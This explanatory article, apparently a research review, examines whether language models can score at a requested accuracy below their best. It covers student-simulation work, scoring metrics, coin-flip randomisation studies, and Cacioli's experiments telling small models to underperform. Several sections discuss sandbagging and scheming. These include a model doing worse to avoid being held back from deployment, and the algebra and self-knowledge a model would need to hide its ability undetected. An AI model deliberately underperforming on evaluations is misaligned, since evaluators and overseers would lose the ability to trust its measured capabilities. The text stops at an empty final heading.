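# Whether language models can hit a target accuracy when told to underperform

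## What it means to ask a model for a set score

When developers test a language model, they nearly always want the highest score it can reach, but people sometimes want a lower one. A trainee teacher, for example, can practise on a simulated pupil only if the pupil gets some of the fractions wrong. Safety researchers who rely on test results also have reason to ask whether a model could hold its score at a chosen level below its best. The *target accuracy* is the share of questions the model is asked to get right, and the *realised accuracy* is the share it then gets right.

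The tests are mostly benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. A multiple-choice item gives a question and several lettered options, usually with one right answer, and a script can mark the reply by comparing letters. A test-taker who knows nothing should score near the *chance level*, the accuracy of random guessing. The chance level is 25% for the four-option school mathematics items in *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (Apartsin, Sason and Aperstein, 2026). It is 10% for the ten-option items in *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), which come from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level benchmark. A score far below the chance level usually means that the test-taker could identify the right option and chose another, which is called *answer-aware avoidance*.

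*Baseline accuracy* is the share of questions a model gets right when the researcher simply asks it to answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, Cacioli measured a baseline of 63% on psychology questions and 30% on law. To score 50%, the model would have to underperform on the psychology questions, but on the law questions it can't score that high. The baseline also helps researchers interpret a score because, as Apartsin and colleagues point out, a model at 50% may be suppressing a skill as requested, finding the material hard, or using a flawed method that sometimes gives right answers.

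Researchers have two main ways of asking for a lower score, and one is to write an instruction. A chat model usually receives a *system prompt*, which sets out how it should behave, and then a user prompt with the task. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) lists the possible student abilities in order in the system prompt, and puts the question, the ability level wanted and even the correct answer in the user prompt. Cacioli varied only the system prompt, so that any change in the score came from the instruction.

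*Persona prompting* means describing a person to a model and asking it to answer as that person. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) told models that they were simulating a Norwegian fifth-grader in a reading test and asked for the answer a typical 10- or 11-year-old would give. They also told the models, "The student may not always answer correctly."

The other way is *fine-tuning*, which changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples. The prompt can then be very short. In *SMART* (2025), the system prompt for the simulated student is one line naming an ability level, because the model learns the task from data and depends less on instructions.

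### Low, at a level, or like somebody

"Do badly on this test" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A researcher may just want a low score. Cacioli's main instruction was to "deliberately underperform on this evaluation", and any drop below baseline would satisfy it. An extreme version is to pick the option least likely to be right, which amounts to a target of zero.

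A researcher may instead name a level, such as half the questions. The model can then score too high or too low, and falling from 90% to 10% is as much a failure as not falling at all. This tests the question most directly, but few usable experiments do it. Apartsin and colleagues come close. They give the model a list of mathematical skills, each marked as retained or forgotten, and check its accuracy on each, but they don't ask for any level between full retention and complete forgetting.

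A researcher may instead want the answers that a particular weaker test-taker would give. *PS²* (2026) defines this task as building a simulated student from a description of a proficiency level, so that its responses match those of real students at that level. The target accuracy is implied. Balog and Bakken compared their simulated fifth-graders with real pupils who got 68.7% of the questions right, so 68.7% is the target, although nobody told the model this. To match real pupils, the model must also do worse on the questions they find harder.

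The three instructions can have very different effects. On economics questions, Cacioli's Qwen model scored 54.6% at baseline, 54.8% when told to underperform, 53.9% when told to answer as a struggling undergraduate (tested on about a third of the questions), and 2.4% when told to choose the least likely answer. The last score shows that the model could avoid right answers, so an inability to do so does not explain why the first two instructions failed.

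Many prompts also leave the target undefined. Cacioli's underperformance prompt went on to ask the model to perform like "a much weaker model" without saying which, and the struggling undergraduate it described was not based on any group of real students. Researchers can then report whether the score fell, but not whether it hit a target. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) deliberately gives little description of the low, average and high proficiency levels it sets through system-level instructions, because it also studies how models interpret those words.

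### Failing on instruction and failing by choice

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. It includes *instructed underperformance*, where someone prompts the model to score below its baseline, and the more worrying case where a model does so without being asked. Evidence about the first case does not transfer easily to the second.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers do not share. They separate capability, whether a system can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. Their example is a much-cited sandbagging experiment in which researchers instructed models to answer wrongly where a right answer might give away dangerous information, and compared the results with those under an ordinary instruction. The models did worse when told to, but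 this is weak evidence of strategy because, Summerfield and colleagues argue, it does not rule out the explanation that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible".

They also describe an experiment nearer the border. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, and also told it that it would not enter deployment if it got more than 50% of its answers right. It did worse than without that information. As Summerfield and colleagues describe it, this was pressure to fail more than a plain order to fail. Still, the researchers supplied both the goal and the reason for failing, and Summerfield and colleagues object to conflicting-goal set-ups in general that nobody has stated a theory of how a model arbitrates between such goals, so it is unclear when the result counts as scheming and when as obedience. (The 50% here is a ceiling. A model that got everything wrong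 would have stayed under it too.)

One reply is that propensity hardly matters, because a model capable of scheming is dangerous anyway. Summerfield and colleagues accept that capability creates a risk but call it a risk of a different order, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That seems right when the same person writes the instructions and relies on the score, but it is less reassuring when they are different people. A developer could order a model to score low before giving it to an outside evaluator, and the model's obedience would then be the problem. Another reply is that a model capable of scheming today may develop the propensity later. Summerfield and colleagues answer that nobody knows how capability and propensity grow with model size, and that researchers should test them separately.

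The criticism matters less when the question is only whether a model can hit a target score. That is a capability, and the natural way to test it is to instruct the model to score, say, 50%. The test measures how close the model gets, assuming that it tries to comply. A model may try its best to score 50% and still score 80%.

The assumption can fail. When told to underperform, the Qwen model Cacioli tested gave the same letter as at baseline on 62% to 88% of the questions, depending on the subject. An unchanged score may mean that the model did not follow the instruction or that it could not turn the instruction into wrong answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

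### Measuring a miss

*Target error* is a model's actual accuracy minus the target accuracy, in percentage points. When Balog and Bakken had Gemini-3.7-Flash, a Google model, simulate a fifth-grader, it scored 98.5%. The pupils scored 68.7%, so the model's target error was about +30 points. The sign shows whether the model scored above or below the target. Averages over several targets should use the absolute value, because otherwise overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

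A single target can flatter a model. One that scores 50% whatever the request has zero target error when the request happens to be for 50%. The remedy is to try several targets *t₁, t₂, …*, record the realised accuracies *r₁, r₂, …*, and fit a straight line through the pairs. With *t̄* and *r̄* for the averages, its slope is

slope = Σ(*tⱼ* − *t̄*)(*rⱼ* − *r̄*) / Σ(*tⱼ* − *t̄*)²

A slope of 1 means the score moves point for point with the request, and a slope of 0 means the request makes no difference. A slope above 1 means the score changes by more than the request does. The slope should be reported with the target error, since a model that scores 20 points too high at every requested level also has a slope of 1.

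Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) report figures in *HACHIMI-II* that allow the calculation for implied targets. They simulated 7,200 students on 24 items from the natural-sciences part of the Brazilian secondary-school exam, and split the students into thirds by real accuracy. One method gave the model a profile drawn from each student's earlier record and asked it to respond as that student. Their own system, HACHIMI-II, has the model predict in the third person what the student will do.

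| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real students (the implied target) | 22% | 39% | 61% | |
| Role-play from a student profile | 78% | 80% | 82% | 0.10 |
| HACHIMI-II | 15% | 39% | 68% | 1.36 |

A line fitted to three points is rough, but the contrast is clear. The role-played students nearly all score about the same, and they score high. Jiang and colleagues call this effect *competence leakage*, meaning that the answers show knowledge the simulated person should lack. HACHIMI-II spreads its students' scores somewhat too widely. Its errors of −7, 0 and +7 points average zero, so the measure has to use absolute errors.

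*Monotonicity* is a weaker requirement: accuracy should never fall when the requested level rises. Both methods in the table meet it, including the one that misses the weakest third by 56 points. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) states a stricter version, in which a student profile with at least as much mastery as another in every topic must have at least as high an expected correctness on every question. Few simulators could reliably pass this test, and even passing it would show only that the requested levels come out in the right order.

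Apartsin and colleagues have a measure for their lists of skills. For *K* skills, with *kᵢ* equal to 1 for a retained skill and 0 for a forgotten one, and with *aᵢ* for the realised accuracy on each, they compute

RMSE = √[ (1/*K*) Σ(*kᵢ* − *aᵢ*)² ]

where 0 is a perfect match. There is something odd about the zeros. A pupil who had really forgotten fractions would guess, and would get about a quarter of the four-option items right. The measure counts that as an error of 0.25 and prefers a model that gets every one of them wrong, so a good value shows control over the answers without showing that they resemble a pupil's.

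When the target is a whole class of students, the average can be right and the class still wrong, for instance if every simulated pupil scores 69% and the real ones range from 30% to 100%. Researchers therefore compare the two distributions of scores. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which Jiang and colleagues use, is easy to picture for two groups of equal size. Line up the *S* real students by accuracy, line up the simulated ones likewise, and average the gaps between the pairs:

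*W₁* = (1/*S*) Σ |acc₍ₖ₎ − simulated acc₍ₖ₎|

A simulation's *W₁* can improve while its target error gets worse. On the Brazilian exam, HACHIMI-II averaged 38.4% against the real 39.4%, but its *W₁* was 0.169, meaning that the paired students' scores differed by 17 points on average. When Jiang and colleagues removed one component, a stock of ready-made student personas, the simulated average rose to 50.0% while *W₁* improved to 0.142. Which version hits the target better therefore depends on which measure matters more to the reader.

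Balog and Bakken use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how poorly two histograms overlap and is 0 when they are identical. The divergence between two halves of their real pupils was only 0.006. For the six persona-prompted models in their pilot, the divergence from the pupils ranged from 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing had a lower divergence, 0.518, even though its average score of 37.8% was further from the pupils' average than any model's. This is because its scores spread out and overlapped with the pupils' scores, while the models' scores bunched near the top.

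### How far off is off

Some misses are luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of an evaluation as a random draw from a larger pool of possible questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions has a standard error of

SE = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ]

and about 95% of results should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Take a model whose true rate under the request is exactly 50%. With 100 questions the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, and the range is about 10 points either way. Such a model will quite often score 43% or 57%, and nobody should call that a miss. With 500 questions the range narrows to about 4.4 points.

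Those figures are the favourable case. Questions about the same reading passage tend to go right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Splitting a test into parts also widens the range, because each part has fewer questions. Apartsin and colleagues spread 100 questions per grade over several skills, and a skill with 25 questions has a range of nearly 20 points either way at 50% accuracy.

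The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both. For two models near 50% on separate sets of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, which usually shrinks the margin. The capability-tension hypothesis is that a model becomes worse at simulating incompetence as its general capability grows. If a strong model lands 3 points further from the target than a weak one on a few hundred questions, that is almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

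### The same score on different questions

Suppose a weak model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and someone asks a strong model, which could get all 100 right, to perform as the weak one would. The strong model gets a random half wrong. It scores 50%, so its target error is zero.

The strong model's errors are spread at random, so it gets about 25 of the 50 questions that the weak model got right, and misses about 25 of the 50 that the weak model got wrong. The two models therefore agree, both right or both wrong, on about 50 of the 100 questions, the same as two coin flips would.

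How far a model succeeds and fails on the same questions as the test-taker it imitates is its *item-level match*. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out a way of measuring such agreement in order to compare image-recognition networks with people. If two test-takers have accuracies *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors are unrelated, they will agree by chance on a share

*c*exp = *p₁p₂* + (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)

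of the questions, which for two accuracies of 0.5 is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Cohen's kappa then rescales the observed agreement *c*obs so that chance comes out as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

κ = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

The strong model in the example scores 50% and has a kappa of about 0. It would also score 50% if it failed on exactly the questions the weak model got wrong, which would make kappa 1, or on exactly the questions the weak model got right, which would make kappa −1.

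Balog and Bakken ran a similar control. They changed randomly chosen correct answers from persona-prompted models to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. This made the target error zero by construction, but the correlation between what the simulated pupils and the real ones found hard was close to zero. Less artificial simulators can also reach the right score by accident, if they make equal numbers of opposite errors. *StudentSim* (2026) describes two ways in which a prompted simulator fails: it solves problems beyond the student's level, or it exaggerates the student's weakness and misses problems that the student would solve.

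Raw agreement is easy to overinterpret because it mostly restates accuracy, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), also about vision models, observes. The student simulations support this. Jiang and colleagues report that HACHIMI-II gives the same outcome as the real learner on 75% of student–item pairs in a set of third-grade mathematics exercises, and on 61% in a set of diagnostic mathematics questions. Estimates from average scores suggest that the 61% is further above chance. The third-graders averaged 83.1% and their simulated counterparts 82.8%, and two unrelated test-takers at those levels would agree on about 72% of the questions, which puts the 75% between 3 and 4 points above chance. For the diagnostic questions, chance agreement is about 51%, which puts the 61% some 9 points above chance.

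Correlations between question difficulties need the same care. Random guessing gave a correlation of 0.409 with the difficulties in Balog and Bakken's data, higher than any of the plain persona prompts, presumably because a guesser, like a child, does better on true-or-false items than on checkbox items that require exactly the right set of boxes. The question difficulties for the two halves of the real pupils correlated at 0.895, so that is a more sensible ceiling than 1.

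*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that kappa cannot be high when two test-takers' accuracies differ widely, and that it is undefined when both are perfect. If the weak model gets 50% right and its imitator 90%, they can agree on at most 60% of the questions, and only if the weak model also misses every question the imitator misses. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.2.

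## What a model must know and do to reach a target

When a model's baseline accuracy is above the target accuracy, the model has to throw away some right answers, and simple algebra gives the number. Suppose it answers a share *q* of the questions sincerely, meaning that it gives the answer it thinks is right. It gets a share *b* of these right, where *b* is its baseline accuracy. On the remaining questions it tries to fail, but still gets a share *w* right. Its accuracy on the whole test is

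accuracy = *qb* + (1 − *q*)*w*

Setting this equal to the target *t* and solving for *q* gives the *mixing rule*:

*q* = (*t* − *w*) / (*b* − *w*)

The share *w* is usually above zero, because a model that tries to be wrong is sometimes right by accident. Suppose each question has *k* options, and the model avoids the option it believes and picks evenly among the other *k* − 1. It can only be right if its belief was wrong, which happens on a share 1 − *b* of the questions. Even then it has just one chance in *k* − 1 of landing on the right option. Therefore

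*w* = (1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1)

With four options, a baseline of 90% and a target of 50%, *w* = 0.1/3 ≈ 0.033 and *q* = (0.5 − 0.033) / (0.9 − 0.033) ≈ 0.54. On a test of 100 questions, the model should answer 54 sincerely and try to fail the other 46. It will get about 49 of the 54 right and one or two of the 46.

Real models may not pick evenly. A model's second choice is probably right more often than its third, so a model that always switches to its second choice will have a higher *w*. This makes little difference when the baseline is high. Even if the second choice were right on half of the questions that the first choice gets wrong, *q* would only fall from 0.54 to 0.53.

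### The cost of a wrong self-estimate

To use the rule, a model needs to know *b*, and usually nobody tells it. Suppose a model's baseline is 70% but it estimates 100%. It therefore expects no accidental right answers and sets *q* at 0.5 to score 50%. On 100 four-option questions, it gets 35 of its 50 sincere answers right. It also gets 5 of the other 50 right, because *w* is really 0.3/3 = 0.1, so it scores 40%.

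The same calculation works for any misjudgement. Write *b̂* for the baseline that the model believes it has, and *r* for its realised accuracy. Putting *b̂* into the mixing rule and the true *b* into the formula for accuracy gives

*r* − 1/*k* = (*t* − 1/*k*) × (*b* − 1/*k*) / (*b̂* − 1/*k*)

where 1/*k* is the chance level. The model in the example aims 25 points above chance and gets 0.45/0.75 = 60% of the way there, which is 15 points above chance.

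The error is zero when the target equals chance and grows as the target moves away from it. An overconfident model undershoots targets above chance and overshoots targets below it. The same model would score 16% if it aimed for 10%. A high baseline limits the error. A model that gets 90% right and thinks it gets 100% right would score about 47% when it aims for 50%.

Misjudging its own ability throws a model further off target on open-ended tasks such as programming. A model can easily write code that is certain to fail, so *w* is close to zero and the realised accuracy is about *t* × *b*/*b̂*. A model that can solve half of the tasks but thinks it can solve 80% would score 25% when it aims for 40%.

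### Scores above and below chance

The model could also fail questions by guessing, instead of avoiding an answer it believes. Then *w* is 1/*k*. With a baseline of 90%, four options and a target of 50%, *q* becomes 0.25/0.65 ≈ 0.38. The model answers 38 or 39 of every 100 questions sincerely and picks random letters for the rest. It doesn't need to know the right answers to those questions, or even read them. This method can reach any target between the chance level and the baseline.

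To bring its expected score down to a target below chance, a model must use some information about which option is right and avoid that option. Guessing on every question only lowers the expected score to 1/*k* on questions with *k* options. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, and the model's choice does not depend on which option is right, that choice has a 1/*k* probability of being right. Random letters, a repeating pattern and the letter C every time therefore all have the same expected score.

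One low score may still be luck. On 100 four-option questions, about 2% of pure guessers will score 16% or lower. On 500 questions, about 2% will score 21% or lower. A low score can also result from an uneven answer key. If C is the right answer to only 10% of the questions, a model that always answers C scores 10% without knowing anything. Some models do default to one or two letters (positional collapse), so researchers should shuffle the options before they treat a low score as a sign of knowledge.

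How far below chance a model can go depends on how much it knows. Cacioli's Qwen model scored 2.4% on economics, which is lower than the formula for *w* predicts. If the model had avoided its favourite option and picked evenly among the other nine, it would have scored about 5%, so it probably also had some idea which of those nine were plausible.

Anyone who suspects sandbagging can tell that a model is hiding knowledge if it reliably scores below chance, but not if it scores 50% when it could have scored 90%.

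### Which questions to fail

The mixing rule gives the number of questions to fail but not which ones. If the whole test is in one conversation, the model can keep a tally as it answers 54 questions sincerely and fails 46.

Alternatively, the model can randomise, answering each question sincerely with a probability of 0.54. This needs no tally, but the score varies more by chance. For the model with a 90% baseline, the standard error on 100 questions is about 2.5 points if it counts and 5 points if it randomises. On long tests, however, models lose count. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for 1,024 random values in one reply, and the models struggled to produce the right number of values.

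The model can also deliberately fail the questions it finds hardest. This looks more like what a weaker test-taker would do, although questions that are hard for a model may not be hard for a child. It also changes the calculation of how many questions to fail, because the model's accuracy on the questions it answers sincerely no longer equals its baseline accuracy on the whole test.

Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which the model always gets right, and 40 hard ones, of which it gets 75% right. Its baseline is 90%, as before. If it answers 54 easy questions sincerely and tries to fail the rest, it scores about 57%, because it gets about 3 of the hard questions right by accident. To score 50%, it should answer only about 47 easy questions sincerely. To work this out, it has to know both its average accuracy and how its accuracy varies from question to question.

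Researchers often send each question in a separate conversation, so the model has no record of how many questions it has already answered or failed. If it reasons that it should get about half of the test right and may as well get this question right, it will probably reason the same way on every question and score 90% instead of about half.

When each question comes in a separate conversation, a model can still fail the hard ones, but it must judge from a single question whether that question is among the harder ones on a test it has not seen. It can also fail questions at random if it has a source of randomness.

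That source is normally the software that runs the model. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one of them. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the software draws a token other than the most probable one. At a temperature of zero, decoding is deterministic because the software always takes the most probable token. A model that gives a sincere answer a 54% probability on every question will then answer them all sincerely and score 90%. If that probability is 46%, it will try to get every question wrong and score about 3%.

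Even then, a model could use differences between the questions to decide which ones to answer sincerely. It could, for instance, choose only those with an even number of words. This needs neither memory nor randomness, but the model would have to think of the method and count the words correctly.

### Whether models can produce a requested probability

Several groups have tested the simplest form of randomising by asking models to act as a biased coin. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, told models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each probability. When told to answer "1" with a probability of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2% of the calls. It almost always answered "0" when the stated probability was below 50% and "1" when it was above. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference, and seven other models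 behaved the same way.

The models seemed to understand the task. Yang and Zhang, of Biostate AI, also gave five models a genetics problem in which a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well. Of the earlier fragments, 1,000 had matched gene A and 1,500 had matched gene B. All five models worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they almost never did so.

A habitual preference for certain words was not the cause either. Gemini strongly preferred "sun" when asked for an even split between "sun" and "moon", but it never chose "sun" when the researchers listed it first and asked for it 49% of the time.

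If a model decided whether to answer each test question sincerely the way it flips coins, its score would jump as the target rose. With a 90% baseline and four options, *q*, the probability of answering sincerely, passes one half when the target passes about 47%. A request for 45% would then produce a score of about 3%, and a request for 50% would produce 90%. Randomising could therefore miss the target badly, though this is an extrapolation from coin flips, and a test question also has a right answer that can draw the model towards it.

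Other experiments also found large misses, though not always such a sharp jump. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 calls for each. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave too many 1s. Its share of 1s missed the requested share by an average of about 25 percentage points when the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, and by about 12 when the prompt stated the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed from model to model, and letting the models reason at greater length did not reliably help.

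In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could sample from 15 distributions. One was a coin that should come up 1 in 70% of flips. They drew 1,000 samples from each model in two ways, by separate calls and in one long reply, and used statistical tests to check whether the samples fit the distribution. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. In one long reply, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%.

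Those pass rates make the long replies look worse at hitting a target score than they are. With 1,000 samples, a statistical test can reject a coin that is only a few percentage points off, and many of the distributions were far more complicated than a coin. The average gap between the requested and actual shares is more informative. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the three coin-flip experiments, which allow a rough comparison.

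| | Separate calls | Several flips in one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Zhang: Gemini 2.5 Pro, all probabilities | about 25 | 12.5 (two flips), 6.2 (three), 3.5 (ten) |
| Xiao and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B, all probabilities, average of four wordings | 20 | |
| Zhao and colleagues: median of 11 models, 70% coin | 31 | 6 (1,000 flips) |

A model that always gave the likelier side of a coin would miss by 25 points on average over all probabilities, and by 30 points on the 70% coin. So with separate calls, most of the models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment did about as badly as if they had answered "1" every time.

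Models match a target probability much better when they make all the flips in one reply, because they can correct for earlier flips. When Yang and Zhang asked for two flips with a just under 50% chance of "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". These corrections make the results less varied than chance would. In sets of ten flips at 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" nearly every time, while random flips would often give none, two or three.

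Such regularity mostly helps a model hit a target score, because it amounts to counting. But it introduces rounding error, since one in ten is 10% and the request was for 15%. One model, Qwen 3, gave no "1" in 98.8% of the sets.

Showing a model its past choices has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick digits evenly. Its picks were reasonably even when each prompt listed all the earlier ones, but remained strongly biased when the prompt listed only the last one. A researcher who wants a model to hit a target across separate conversations could therefore try telling it in each prompt how many questions it has failed so far.

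### Randomness and model size

Larger models have not been clearly better at this. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how often a coin lands on heads, then measured the probability each model gave to "heads" as the next word. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially for coins that always or never land on heads.

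To isolate the effect of size, the researchers tested Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found no substantial difference between sizes. Adding example flips to the prompt reduced the bias more than increasing model size did, although even 100 examples did not fully correct it. These models are small by current standards, and predicting coin flips is not quite the same task as simulating them.

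Gu and colleagues also found no improvement in larger models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B failed every statistical test of whether they could sample from a simple distribution, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In a more practical test, Gu and colleagues told models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker who always chose the least guarded server would succeed 75% of the time. Against two of the three Gemini models, the attacker would have succeeded 99.9% of the time.

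The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may partly explain why models randomise poorly. When Gu and colleagues asked OLMo3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, for a random digit, it gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. The raw model from the same family gave no digit more than 14%. If this holds more widely, models could become less able to randomise as developers make them more useful, whatever effect model size has.

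Larger models do perform better when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to use it to choose from a list. The model can then calculate its choice. To answer sincerely 54% of the time, for example, it would do so whenever the number is below 0.54. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed to choose evenly among ten digits, but models with 4 billion or more succeeded. Larger Qwen3 models could also produce uneven splits, such as 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%.

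Xiao and colleagues got a similar benefit from a more elaborate procedure. A program flipped a fair coin and showed the model the result, and the model either kept the result or had the program flip again. This cut Llama's average gap from about 20 points to 6.

### Whether models can predict their own accuracy

A model also needs an estimate of how well it would do if it tried. For counting or randomising, an estimate of its average accuracy is enough. To fail the hard questions, it must also identify which questions it is likely to get wrong.

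In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured both abilities on 1,140 Python programming tasks. They asked each model to estimate the probability that it would solve each task, then separately had it attempt the task. Every model overestimated its success rate.

Most models could nevertheless tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. This was measured as the probability that a model had given a higher estimate to a task it solved than to one it failed, which is 50% if the estimates are uninformative. Newer and more capable GPT and Llama models were no better on either count. More capable Claude models were better on both, but most Claude models were still worse than several GPT and Llama models at telling easy tasks from hard ones.

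*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), an earlier write-up of the programming measurements by the same researchers, reports that GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted an even-odds bet on every task. The estimates of a model like this are a very poor guide to its baseline, even if they contain some information about which tasks are harder.

Feedback helped some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, paying a dollar for each success and taking one for each failure. They selected the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Models that accepted a contract learned the result before the next offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. All the models still predicted a success rate above 50% at the end. A model taking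 an ordinary benchmark gets no feedback on which answers were right.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that current models would undershoot a target score by a wide margin, and that evaluators would probably notice. The mixing rule supports this for hard programming tasks, where a model often fails and an attempt to fail rarely produces a correct program by accident. On a multiple-choice test that the model finds easy, the same overconfidence would put its score only a few points below the target.

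The researchers did not ask models to hit a target in these experiments. In the two described above, they switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, they allowed reasoning, and reasoning models did no better than the others at predicting their success. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

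Most other work also finds that models are overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports overconfidence in AI agents that predict their own success. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which five models overestimated by 20% to 60% the chance that their answers to reasoning problems were correct. It also cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence became more accurate as models grew, so the lack of a trend in the GPT and Llama families may not be general. However, that study asked about confidence in answers, and it may be easier for a model to judge an answer it has already written than to predict its success on a task it hasn't attempted.

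Part of the problem may be how models are asked about their limits. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-report from 12 models on 38 tasks. Models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a task would take predicted whether they would get it right better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. A model may therefore have more usable information about its own limits than its stated confidence suggests.

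*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of questions about a model's own behaviour, including how likely it is to answer a given question correctly. Models had some skill but were far from perfect, and more capable models did not always rank higher on individual tasks. Training three open models on such questions improved their overall skill.

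Their skill score compares a model's predictions with those of a dummy predictor that gives the model's true average accuracy for every question. A model that knows its average exactly but cannot tell which questions it is more likely to get wrong therefore has a skill of zero. It would still have all the self-knowledge it needs to reach a target accuracy by counting or randomising.

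## Prompts that ask for a low score or a set score

Most experiments on instructed underperformance set no target score, but they show how models behave when told to fail. According to a second-hand account by Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, van der Weij and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models could underperform selectively when told to. Cacioli's own three studies of small models, published in 2026, provide the most detailed evidence.

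### Telling small models to underperform

Cacioli's April 2026 pilot tested Meta's Llama-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro in each of four subjects, once under an ordinary system prompt and once under a prompt that told it to underperform and to act "as if you were a much weaker model". On about a third of the questions, it also had to pick the option least likely to be correct.

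The idea came from clinical psychology. A psychologist who suspects a patient of faking memory loss can give a test with two options per question and look for a score far below chance. Few people who fake score that low, but those who do reveal that they are faking. Cacioli wanted to know whether models told to underperform would also score far below chance.

Cacioli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The idea would count as supported if at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% chance level. With 500 questions, a score had to be about 6% or lower to qualify.

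None of the 12 did. The lowest score under the instruction to underperform was 15.6%, as the table of accuracies shows.

| | Physics | Law | Psychology | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B:** baseline | 27.4% | 26.4% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| Told to underperform | 16.6% | 15.6% | 41.8% | 30.0% |
| Told to pick the least likely option | 10.8% | 15.1% | 34.3% | 24.7% |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B:** baseline | 33.8% | 30.0% | 63.2% | 54.6% |
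| Told to underperform | 26.8% | 30.6% | 61.6% | 54.8% |
| Told to pick the least likely option | 3.0% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| **Phi-3.5-mini:** baseline | 25.7% | 27.4% | 62.6% | 52.2% |
| Told to underperform | 22.4% | 23.8% | 60.4% | 51.2% |
| Told to pick the least likely option | 5.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Only Llama clearly followed the instruction. Depending on the subject, it missed 35% to 70% of the questions it had answered correctly at baseline. Qwen lost 7 points in physics and almost nothing elsewhere, and Phi lost between 1 and 4 points. Llama's scores hardly changed when Cacioli warned it that the test was high-stakes and that people would scrutinise its errors, so the prompt's threatening tone does not explain the drop.

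Llama's drop in accuracy also varied a lot between subjects. It kept about two-thirds of its accuracy above chance in psychology, but about one-third in law. So asking for "a much weaker model" did not produce a fixed level of ability across subjects.

Asking for the least likely option produced the opposite pattern. Qwen and Phi, which had mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, fell below chance in every subject, except for Qwen in law. Llama never fell below chance. When asked for the least likely answer in psychology, it still chose the right one 34.3% of the time, which is strange for a model that normally gets 57.6% right. A prompt to act as a contrarian lowered Llama's scores further, but never below 10.2%.

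Cacioli's explanation for Qwen and Phi is that "deliberately underperform", unlike "pick the least likely option", describes an outcome for the whole test and does not specify how to answer each question. This seems plausible, but the models may also have resisted an instruction to do badly, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### How favourite letters lower a score

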